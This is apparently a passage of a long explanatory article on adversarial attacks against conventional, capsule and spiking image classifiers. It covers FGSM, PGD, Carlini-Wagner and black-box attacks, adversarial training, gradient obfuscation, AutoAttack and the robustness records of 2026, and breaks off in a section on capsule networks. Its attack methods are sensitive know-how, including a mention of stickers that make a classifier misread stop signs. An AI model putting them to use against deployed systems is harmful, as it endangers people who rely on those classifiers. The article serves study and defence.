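# Adversarial attacks on deep, capsule and spiking neural networks: how the three architectures differ in vulnerability

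## Three kinds of neural network and what an attack on them is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually an image. A person still recognises the altered image as a stop sign or a handwritten 7, but the model puts it in another class. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the American standards institute NIST (2025) lists adversarial examples against spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks.

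Most of the research since then concerns conventional deep networks, which are layered networks of continuous-valued neurons, usually convolutional. Researchers developed the alternatives, capsule and spiking networks, for reasons other than resisting attacks. A capsule network groups neurons into vectors, so that one unit can represent both the presence of an object and its position, size or slant. A spiking network computes with discrete pulses over time, roughly as biological neurons do, and its main attraction is that specialised chips can run it on very little power. All three can classify images, so an attacker can try the same kind of attack on each, but they differ in how they compute the class from the pixels.

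### From pixels to class in a conventional network

An image enters a network as an array of numbers, three per pixel if it is in colour. A convolutional layer slides small grids of learned weights (kernels) across that array and outputs a weighted sum at every position. These sums then pass through a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After several such layers, the network has a set of feature maps, each with large values wherever some pattern occurs in the image. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) describes a common design in which a pooling layer averages each map over all positions and a linear layer combines the averages into one number per class.

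These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 3, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the network predicts the first class. The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the output is as −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

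An attacker can apply the same method to the input by holding the weights fixed, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many small ones. These attacks depend on the quality of the gradient, which has to pass through unusual components in both capsule and spiking networks.

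### Capsules, votes and routing

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) set out the standard capsule design. A capsule outputs a vector, whereas an ordinary neuron outputs a single number. The vector's length represents the probability that a feature or object is present, and its direction describes properties such as width or the thickness of a pen stroke. The paper's network for MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits, starts with two convolutional layers. The output of the second layer forms 32×6×6 = 1,152 primary capsules of eight numbers each. The next layer has ten class capsules of sixteen numbers each, one for each digit.

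Each primary capsule i makes a separate prediction of what each class capsule j should be. It does so by multiplying its own vector uᵢ by a learned matrix:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

This prediction is usually called a vote, and the MNIST network produces 11,520 of them per image. Dynamic routing weights the votes iteratively, giving more weight to those that agree with each other. Every vote has a running score bᵢⱼ, which starts at zero, and each round of routing goes as follows.

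1. Softmax turns the scores of each primary capsule into coupling coefficients cᵢⱼ, which sum to one over the classes. Each class capsule then adds up its weighted votes: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ.
2. A squashing function changes the length of that sum but not its direction: vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖).
3. The agreement between each vote and the result, the scalar product vⱼ · ûᵢⱼ, goes onto the score bᵢⱼ.

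In the first round, each capsule's coefficient for every class is 0.1. If a capsule's vote for one class then has an agreement of 0.5 and its other nine votes have an agreement of 0, its coefficient for that class rises to 0.15 and the others fall to 0.09. Further rounds widen the gap. With three rounds and the reconstruction network described below, Sabour and colleagues reached a test error of 0.25% on MNIST, against 0.39% for a convolutional baseline with more than four times as many parameters.

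The squashing function maps a length of 0.1 to about 0.01, a length of 1 to 0.5 and a length of 10 to 0.99. Output lengths therefore stay below one and can serve as class scores: the longest class capsule is the prediction. In place of cross-entropy, the network trains on a margin loss, which for class k is

Lₖ = Tₖ max(0, 0.9 − ‖vₖ‖)² + 0.5 (1 − Tₖ) max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − 0.1)²

Here Tₖ is 1 if the class is present in the image and 0 if it is not. A correct capsule longer than 0.9 costs nothing, and neither does a wrong one shorter than 0.1. This detail matters for attacks, because on an image that the network classifies with confidence the margin loss is exactly zero and so is its gradient. An attacker who follows that loss has nothing to follow. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, use another loss: they take the logarithm of each capsule's length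 as a logit and apply softmax and cross-entropy as usual. (Softmax undoes the logarithm, so the resulting probability is simply one length divided by the sum of all of them.)

The last component is a reconstruction network, a decoder of three fully connected layers that redraws the input image from the class capsules. During training it receives the vector of the correct class, with all the other class capsules set to zero. Sabour and colleagues multiply the squared pixel error of the redrawing by 0.0005 and add it to the loss, which trains each class capsule to encode the digit's shape well enough to redraw it. The decoder is not used to choose the class, but it can still be run after training, and a poor redrawing may indicate that the input does not match the predicted class.

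### Spikes, thresholds and time

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential, and emits a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The model in general use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write it in discrete time steps t:

U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − θS[t−1]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] > θ, and 0 otherwise

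U is the membrane potential, X the input, W a learned weight, θ the threshold and S the output spike. The neuron integrates by adding the weighted input to what remains of the previous potential, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much remains. If the potential exceeds θ, the neuron fires, then resets by subtracting θ at the next step. Some versions reset the potential to a fixed value instead. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these.

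With β = 0.9, θ = 1 and a steady weighted input of 0.3, the potential climbs through 0.30, 0.57 and 0.81 to 1.03, so the neuron fires at the fourth step. At the fifth step, the potential is 0.23. A steady input of 0.09 never produces a spike, because the leak keeps the potential below 0.9.

The network runs for a fixed window of T time steps and usually predicts the class whose output neuron fired most often. In some designs the output neurons never spike, and the class is read from their potentials. A photograph has no time dimension, so an encoding has to spread it over the window. Rate coding treats a pixel's brightness as the probability of a spike at each step. A pixel at 0.8 gives about 80 spikes in 100 steps, at random moments, so the same picture gives a different spike train on every run. Direct encoding feeds the unchanged pixel values into the first layer at every step, and that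 layer's neurons produce the spikes. *Efficient Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Temporally-Truncated Local Backpropagation through Time* (2022) uses direct encoding on the grounds that rate coding is slow to train and loses precision.

Each pixel of an event camera works independently and reports changes of brightness as they happen, so the camera needs no such conversion. Each report, called an event, has a position, a time stamp and a polarity (brighter or darker). Software commonly groups the events into T frames, each covering a short interval. Each frame has two channels, one per polarity, and a value of 1 means that an event occurred at that pixel.

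Spiking networks are hard to train with gradients because a neuron's spike is a step function of its potential. The derivative of that step is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is ill defined, so no useful gradient passes through the neuron (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019, *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*). One solution, called conversion, is to train a conventional network and then replace its neurons with spiking ones whose firing rates approximate the original activations. The approximation typically needs many time steps.

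The other common method is the surrogate gradient. The network still spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass replaces the derivative of the step with that of a smooth function, such as a steep sigmoid. The calculation runs back through the time steps as well as the layers. According to *Stabilizing Spiking Neuron Training* (2022), a sharp surrogate passes gradient mostly for potentials close to the threshold and a flatter one over a wider range, and either can pass gradient through a neuron that has not fired. Neftci and colleagues concluded from the variety of shapes used successfully that training does not depend critically on the details. An attacker also needs a surrogate to get a gradient on the pixels. A shape that works for training may not work for an attack, because training averages its errors over thousands of images, while an attacker needs the right direction for one.

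### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

A robustness figure measures how well a network resists a particular attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask evaluators to always state a threat model, meaning their assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

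Attacks differ mainly in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into three types. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class and can estimate a gradient from many queries. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the real target. Grey-box attacks lie between white-box and black-box attacks, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box attacks are the sensible default for comparing architectures, even though few real attackers have that access, because a model that withstands an attacker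 with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold.

An attack is either untargeted or targeted. Let C(x) be the class that the model assigns to input x, y the true class and x′ the altered input. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted adversarial example by C(x′) ≠ y and a targeted one by C(x′) = y\*, where y\* is a class the attacker chooses. With ten classes, nine outcomes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

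Attacks also differ in when they happen. Evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, alter the inputs a trained model receives in use without changing the model itself. Poisoning attacks interfere with training by altering the data or the model's parameters. A backdoor attack combines the two, as the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger an error.

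### Budgets and the pixel scale

Evaluations require the distance between x and x′ to stay within a perturbation budget ε. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the new label would be correct. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value in the array, so every value may change by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

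CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, can be used to compare the norms. Each image has 32×32 pixels and three colours, so it has 3,072 values. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255 as the most common setting. This lets an attacker shift every value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value shifts that far, the ℓ2 distance is 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a shift of only 0.018 per value when spread evenly, but it would also allow an attacker to change a single value from 0 to 1 instead.

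An attack budget can't be interpreted without the scale of the pixel values, which is easy to leave out of a paper. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Some researchers feed the network those numbers, others rescale them to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, and others subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. A budget of ε = 0.1 allows a change of about 25 grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale, which is often visible, and about 13 on the −1-to-1 scale. On the 0-to-255 scale it allows a tenth of a level, which is too small to alter the stored image. Two papers can therefore report the same ε while allowing changes that differ in size by a factor of 255. Gu, Wu and Tresp report the scale along with their budgets. Their pixels run from 0 to 1, and they use ℓ∞ budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.047 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and an ℓ2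 budget of 1.0 for both.

Budgets of this kind don't represent real attackers well, since they may prefer putting a sticker on a road sign to changing every pixel invisibly. Carlini and colleagues accept this, but argue that a model which fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

### Measures of robustness

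Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Ideally, it would be measured under the best possible attack, but that usually takes too much computation. An actual attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, which is known as certified robustness.

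The fooling rate, or attack success rate, measures failures instead, as a share of either all images or only those the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model is right on 90% of clean images and on 18% after an attack, the attack has fooled it on 72% of all images, or 80% of those it originally had right. The fooling rate also does not show clean accuracy, so a network with lower clean accuracy can have a lower fooling rate than a better network and still be wrong more often under attack.

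Mean distortion is the average size of the smallest change the attacker can find for each image that causes a misclassification, with no fixed budget. A larger average suggests a more robust model. Like robust accuracy, mean distortion can overestimate robustness, because the attack may miss a smaller change that would have worked.

Mean distortion and accuracy at a fixed budget can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose an attack must change half the images by a distance of 0.01 and the other half by 0.09 to fool model A, but must change every image by 0.04 to fool model B. Model A has the higher mean distortion, 0.05 against 0.04, but at a budget of 0.03 it classifies only half of the images correctly, while model B still classifies all of them correctly. A claim that one architecture is more robust than another should therefore specify the measure and preferably include a curve of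 accuracy over many budgets.

### Where the architectures could respond differently

The weights between two layers of a conventional network stay fixed after training, but a capsule network's coupling coefficients depend on the image, so a perturbation changes both the votes and how much each vote counts. This could help the defender, because if a perturbation corrupts only a few votes, they disagree with the majority and routing reduces their influence. It could equally help the attacker, because once enough votes have shifted together, routing strengthens the new majority. To compute a gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through every round of softmax and squashing. This is slow, and the resulting gradient may be too distorted to help find adversarial examples that do exist, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. If the defender also uses the reconstruction network to screen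 inputs, the attacker has to produce a convincing reconstruction as well as the wrong class.

For spiking networks the obvious candidate is the threshold. In the example above, with a steady input of 0.3, the neuron first fired at the fourth step. Raising the input to 0.31 doesn't change when it first fires, but lowering it to 0.29 leaves the potential at 0.997 at that step, just short of the threshold, and the spike comes one step late. A small change may have no effect or may flip a spike, depending on how close the potential already was to the threshold. By Wang and colleagues' formula for random Gaussian noise, a neuron whose potential lies one standard deviation of the noise from its threshold changes state with a probability of 16%, and one three standard deviations away with a probability of about 0.1%. An attacker's perturbation is not random, however, and can push many neurons towards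 their thresholds together. Surrogate gradients also peak near the threshold, so a gradient-based attack draws much of its signal from the neurons that flip most easily.

What an attacker can change in a spiking network's input depends on how that input is encoded over time. Under direct encoding, one altered image enters the network at every step. Rate coding converts pixels to spikes at random, so the attacker has to find a change that works on average over many possible spike trains. With event-camera data, the attacker can alter each time step separately, which offers far more places to interfere, but the values are only 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ budget below 1 permits no valid change. For binary inputs like these, Carlini and colleagues suggest the ℓ0 norm, which counts the values that differ. For event data, this is the number of entries that an attacker switches on or off. A budget of fifty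 altered events cannot be converted into a budget of eight grey levels, so a spiking network tested on event data and a convolutional network tested on photographs have not faced the same attacker, even if both papers report robust accuracy.

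## Attacks on deep networks since 2013

Researchers developed most of the standard attacks against conventional networks and later adapted them to capsule and spiking ones. They also learned to distinguish a network that resists an attack from one on which the attack isn't working properly.

Szegedy and colleagues, one of the two groups that made the discovery in 2013, treated it as an optimisation problem. Among all valid images x′ that the classifier C puts in a chosen class t, they looked for the one closest to the original x:

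minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² subject to C(x′) = t and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

An optimiser can't work with the condition C(x′) = t directly, because a label jumps from one class to another with no slope in between. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, they replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c‖x − x′‖₂² + L(x′, t)

The loss L is small when the network confidently predicts t. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, while a value that is too small changes the image more than necessary. The attack solves the problem for several values of c, using the general-purpose optimiser L-BFGS, and keeps the closest image that fools the network. The average distortion was as low as 0.062, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that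 random sampling around an image was a poor way to find such images. The altered images also often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

### One gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Early explanations had blamed their extreme non-linearity. In a single linear unit with weights w, adding a perturbation η to the input x changes the output by the scalar product w · η. If each entry of η is limited to magnitude ε, the largest increase comes from setting every entry to +ε or −ε to match the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output then rises by εmn.

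With 784 inputs (the number of pixels in an MNIST digit), weights all of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case shift in a unit's output is 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92. Noise with random signs mostly cancels out, so its typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, n, and here is 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14. If the unit's output is 2 and a sigmoid turns it into a probability, the noise lowers that probability from 0.88 to about 0.87, while the attack lowers it to 0.13. The attack's shift is √n times larger than the noise's, which is 28 times here and about 388 times for a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels. This is why a network can tolerate noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

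A deep network isn't linear, but its loss J is roughly linear close to a given image:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇ₓJ

The same argument now applies with the gradient in place of the weights, and it gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

FGSM needs only one backward pass to compute a perturbation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several linear functions) to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A perturbation of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

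### Many steps, or the shortest way out

FGSM would be optimal if the loss were linear within the budget. In practice the gradient changes within that range, so an attacker does better by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this as follows.

1. Start from a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
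3. Add α · sign(gradient) to δ, where α is the step size.
4. Clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε, and every pixel to its valid range.
5. Repeat, and perhaps start again from other random points.

With a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, projected gradient descent (PGD) can move a pixel from one edge of the budget to the other in eight steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, established PGD as the standard test of robustness. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points per image and argued that a network that resists PGD should also resist every other attack that relies on gradients.

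Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), returns to Szegedy's search for the smallest perturbation but changes the loss. For a target class t and logits z, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ, −κ)

The second term falls as the target's logit overtakes all the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ, a margin the attacker chooses. A binary search finds the smallest c that works. Because this loss uses the logits directly, it still has a gradient when the softmax is saturated. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 110 between two logits gives probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, so the cross-entropy gradient is zero. Defensive distillation trained networks to have very large logits. Earlier attacks failed on these networks, but CW succeeded.

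DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), also looks for a minimal change, in order to measure how robust a classifier is. It treats the network as linear around the current image, which makes the distance to each class boundary easy to compute. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the distance to class ℓ as the gap between the logits of ℓ and the current class, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose one class trails the current class by 2 with a gradient difference of length 4, and another trails by 3 with a length of 10. The distances are 0.5 and 0.3, so DeepFool moves toward the second class even though its logit is lower. It steps to that boundary and repeats the calculation from the new image until the label changes.

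### Attacks without gradients

An attacker can estimate a gradient from the network's scores by changing one pixel value at a time, using two queries per value. A single estimate for a CIFAR-10 image then takes 6,144 queries. Square Attack uses a random search that needs no gradient estimate. It picks a square patch of the image, shifts each colour channel in the patch by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the score for the correct class falls. The patches get smaller as the search goes on.

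The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image the network already puts in a wrong class, such as random noise. In each round, it takes a random sideways step and then a short step towards the original image, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The image thus moves along the boundary between the classes and closer to the original, usually over thousands of queries.

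In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on the substitute network, and so doesn't need to query the target network until the end. A common variant adds momentum, so that each step also follows the average direction of the earlier ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* tests this variant, among others. All these methods leave the network unchanged, unlike backdoors and bit flips.

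### Adversarial training and its costs

The most successful empirical defence is to train on adversarial examples. For network weights θ, training pairs (x, y) and allowed perturbations S, it solves

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack and gave clean and attacked images equal weight. This reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, which fits the linear account.

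However, *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that training on FGSM doesn't protect a network from PGD. Most later work therefore uses PGD for the inner part as well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that with the usual ten steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one.

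Single-step training takes less computation but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly becomes good at resisting single-step attacks but loses its resistance to longer ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. With an added safeguard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18. Only a multi-step method did better in that comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

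Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than their normally trained counterparts. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14 points.

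### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences seemed to work without these drawbacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had no formal proof, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that adversarial examples still existed but attacks could not find them by following the gradient. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

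One of the six was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of bits. With ten bits, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation gives the attacker no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient and get around it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network unchanged in the forward pass, then replaces the layer that blocks the gradient with a similar smooth function in the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, the attacker replaces each step with a ramp. For a filter that returns nearly the same image, such as JPEG compression, the identity function is enough. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. The forward pass has to stay exact, because using the smooth function in both directions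 made the attack far weaker or useless. Surrogate gradients in spiking networks use the same idea.

Randomised defences cause a different problem for attackers, because a gradient computed for one random draw can be misleading for the next. One such defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, which is called expectation over transformation, and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. The technique also suits physical attacks, which must work from many distances and angles. Researchers have used stickers designed in this way to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

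PixelDefend, another of the nine, uses a generative model to clean the image pixel by pixel before classifying it. Backpropagating through this step is like backpropagating through an extremely deep network, where gradients vanish or explode. BPDA avoided the problem by replacing the step with the identity function in the backward pass.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy its developers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
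|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image filters such as quilting | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made it less robust. The network had trained against a weak attack that worked poorly against the encoding, which left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

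Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace them entirely.
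- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

The original results for thermometer encoding showed such a sign, since examples transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Goodfellow and colleagues' figures from 2014 show a weaker one. Their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on FGSM examples generated from an undefended network and 17.9% on those generated from the trained network itself.

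A defence can show none of these five signs and still be weak. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list doesn't cover every case of obfuscation.

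The more demanding rule is to test every defence against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. Athalye and colleagues add that artificially limiting the attacker's computing time is meaningless, since making an attack ten times slower doesn't make the network more robust. They also recommend running several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails. If one attack fools the network on the first half of the test images and another fools it on the second half, accuracy is zero by this measure, even though it is 50% under either attack alone.

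### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and results from different custom attacks are hard to compare. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a standard minimum test with no settings to tune. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other targets specific wrong classes with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so scaling up all the logits doesn't weaken the attack. The third, FAB, searches for a minimal perturbation, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can fool some networks that resist gradient-based attacks only because their gradients are masked.

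AutoAttack is a stricter test than plain PGD, though often only slightly. In CIFAR-10 experiments like those of Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy is about one percentage point higher under 40-step PGD than under AutoAttack.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Unless they come with a proof, it generally excludes models whose input gradients are mostly zero, that give random outputs, or that run an optimisation loop during classification. A spiking network with rate coding has mostly zero gradients and random outputs, so it generally can't be added to this standard ranking for conventional networks without a proof. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and the result that counts for each model is the one from the strongest known attack. AutoAttack flags cases where it may have overestimated a model's robustness.

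*Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models for such problems before the main evaluation. One of its checks is whether white-box and black-box results differ by more than 0.15.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

According to Bunzel, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 was 75.28% in July 2026. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported this result, and the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024. Even the top model therefore fails on about a quarter of the test images under an attack that is hard to see, while a normally trained network can reach 99.5% accuracy on clean images.

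Wu, Song and colleagues came close with a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the leaderboard's best is 62.12%. Wang, Li and colleagues had already reached 71.0% with AdvXL, a training method that Bunzel's count doesn't include (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). They trained a billion-parameter transformer on about a billion images, mostly at low resolution and against weak attacks, then fine-tuned it briefly on larger images and stronger attacks.

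| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, convolutional | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, convolutional | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, transformer | 78.8% | 62.12% |

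The record on CIFAR-10 deserves some caution. Amini and colleagues raised a network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% by adding an operator before each activation function. When a feature is close to its average over the training set, the operator replaces it with that average, which blocks small changes. It also blocks the gradient, which is zero in that range. The method therefore adds a shattered gradient to a network that was already robust. The network reached 73.71% without the operator, so the caution applies only to the gain of 1.57 points, which counts only to the extent that it holds up under BPDA.

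High accuracy against attacks in one norm doesn't guarantee high accuracy in another. AdvXL's model, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, kept 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 2 but only 46.7% under an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes.

### The limits of scale

Most of the progress since the 47% of 2018 has come from larger networks, longer training and more data, including hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this can go by training convolutional networks of many sizes on datasets of different sizes and fitting a formula to their loss under attack. For perfect synthetic data it reads

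L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% that no amount of scale would exceed. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the 2024 generation. This compute estimate is rough because it extrapolates over almost nine orders of magnitude and the formula covers one family of architectures and training methods.

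The ceiling has some independent support. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The sample is small and not neutral, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change or erase the true label of such small images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also argues that adversarially trained ImageNet models don't necessarily categorise images as people do.

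*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for larger models. Across many image models, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the attack success rate by about 13 points. However, that average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, none of which search for the worst case as PGD does. As the linear example showed, a model can resist random changes and still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones.

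Another defense is to use more computation at prediction time. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take both images and text, and found that it can help considerably if training has already given the model some basis for resisting the attack. Extra computation that improved performance on clean data didn't necessarily improve it on attacked data.

Evidence from language models suggests that adversarial training may take less computation, relative to original training, as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate against spam classifiers below 10%. The amount grew roughly as model size to the power of 0.6, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much, while its original training took ten times as much. This held for training against a strong attack, but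 no model trained against a weaker one reached the target.

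## First claims that capsule networks resist attack, 2017 to 2019

After Sabour and colleagues published their capsule network design in 2017, several researchers expected the structure of these networks to make them resistant to attack without the drawbacks of adversarial training. One of the first experiments seemed to confirm this.

### Reasons to expect resistance

Sabour and colleagues presented routing as a replacement for max-pooling, which is common in convolutional networks and keeps only the strongest response in each small region of a feature map. Max-pooling discards the exact position of that response, which a capsule network passes on in its capsules' vectors. This helps the network handle unfamiliar distortions. Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a convolutional one on shifted MNIST digits until both reached 99.2% accuracy, then tested them on digits with small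 affine transformations, such as rotations and shears. The capsule network classified 79% of these correctly and the convolutional network 66%.

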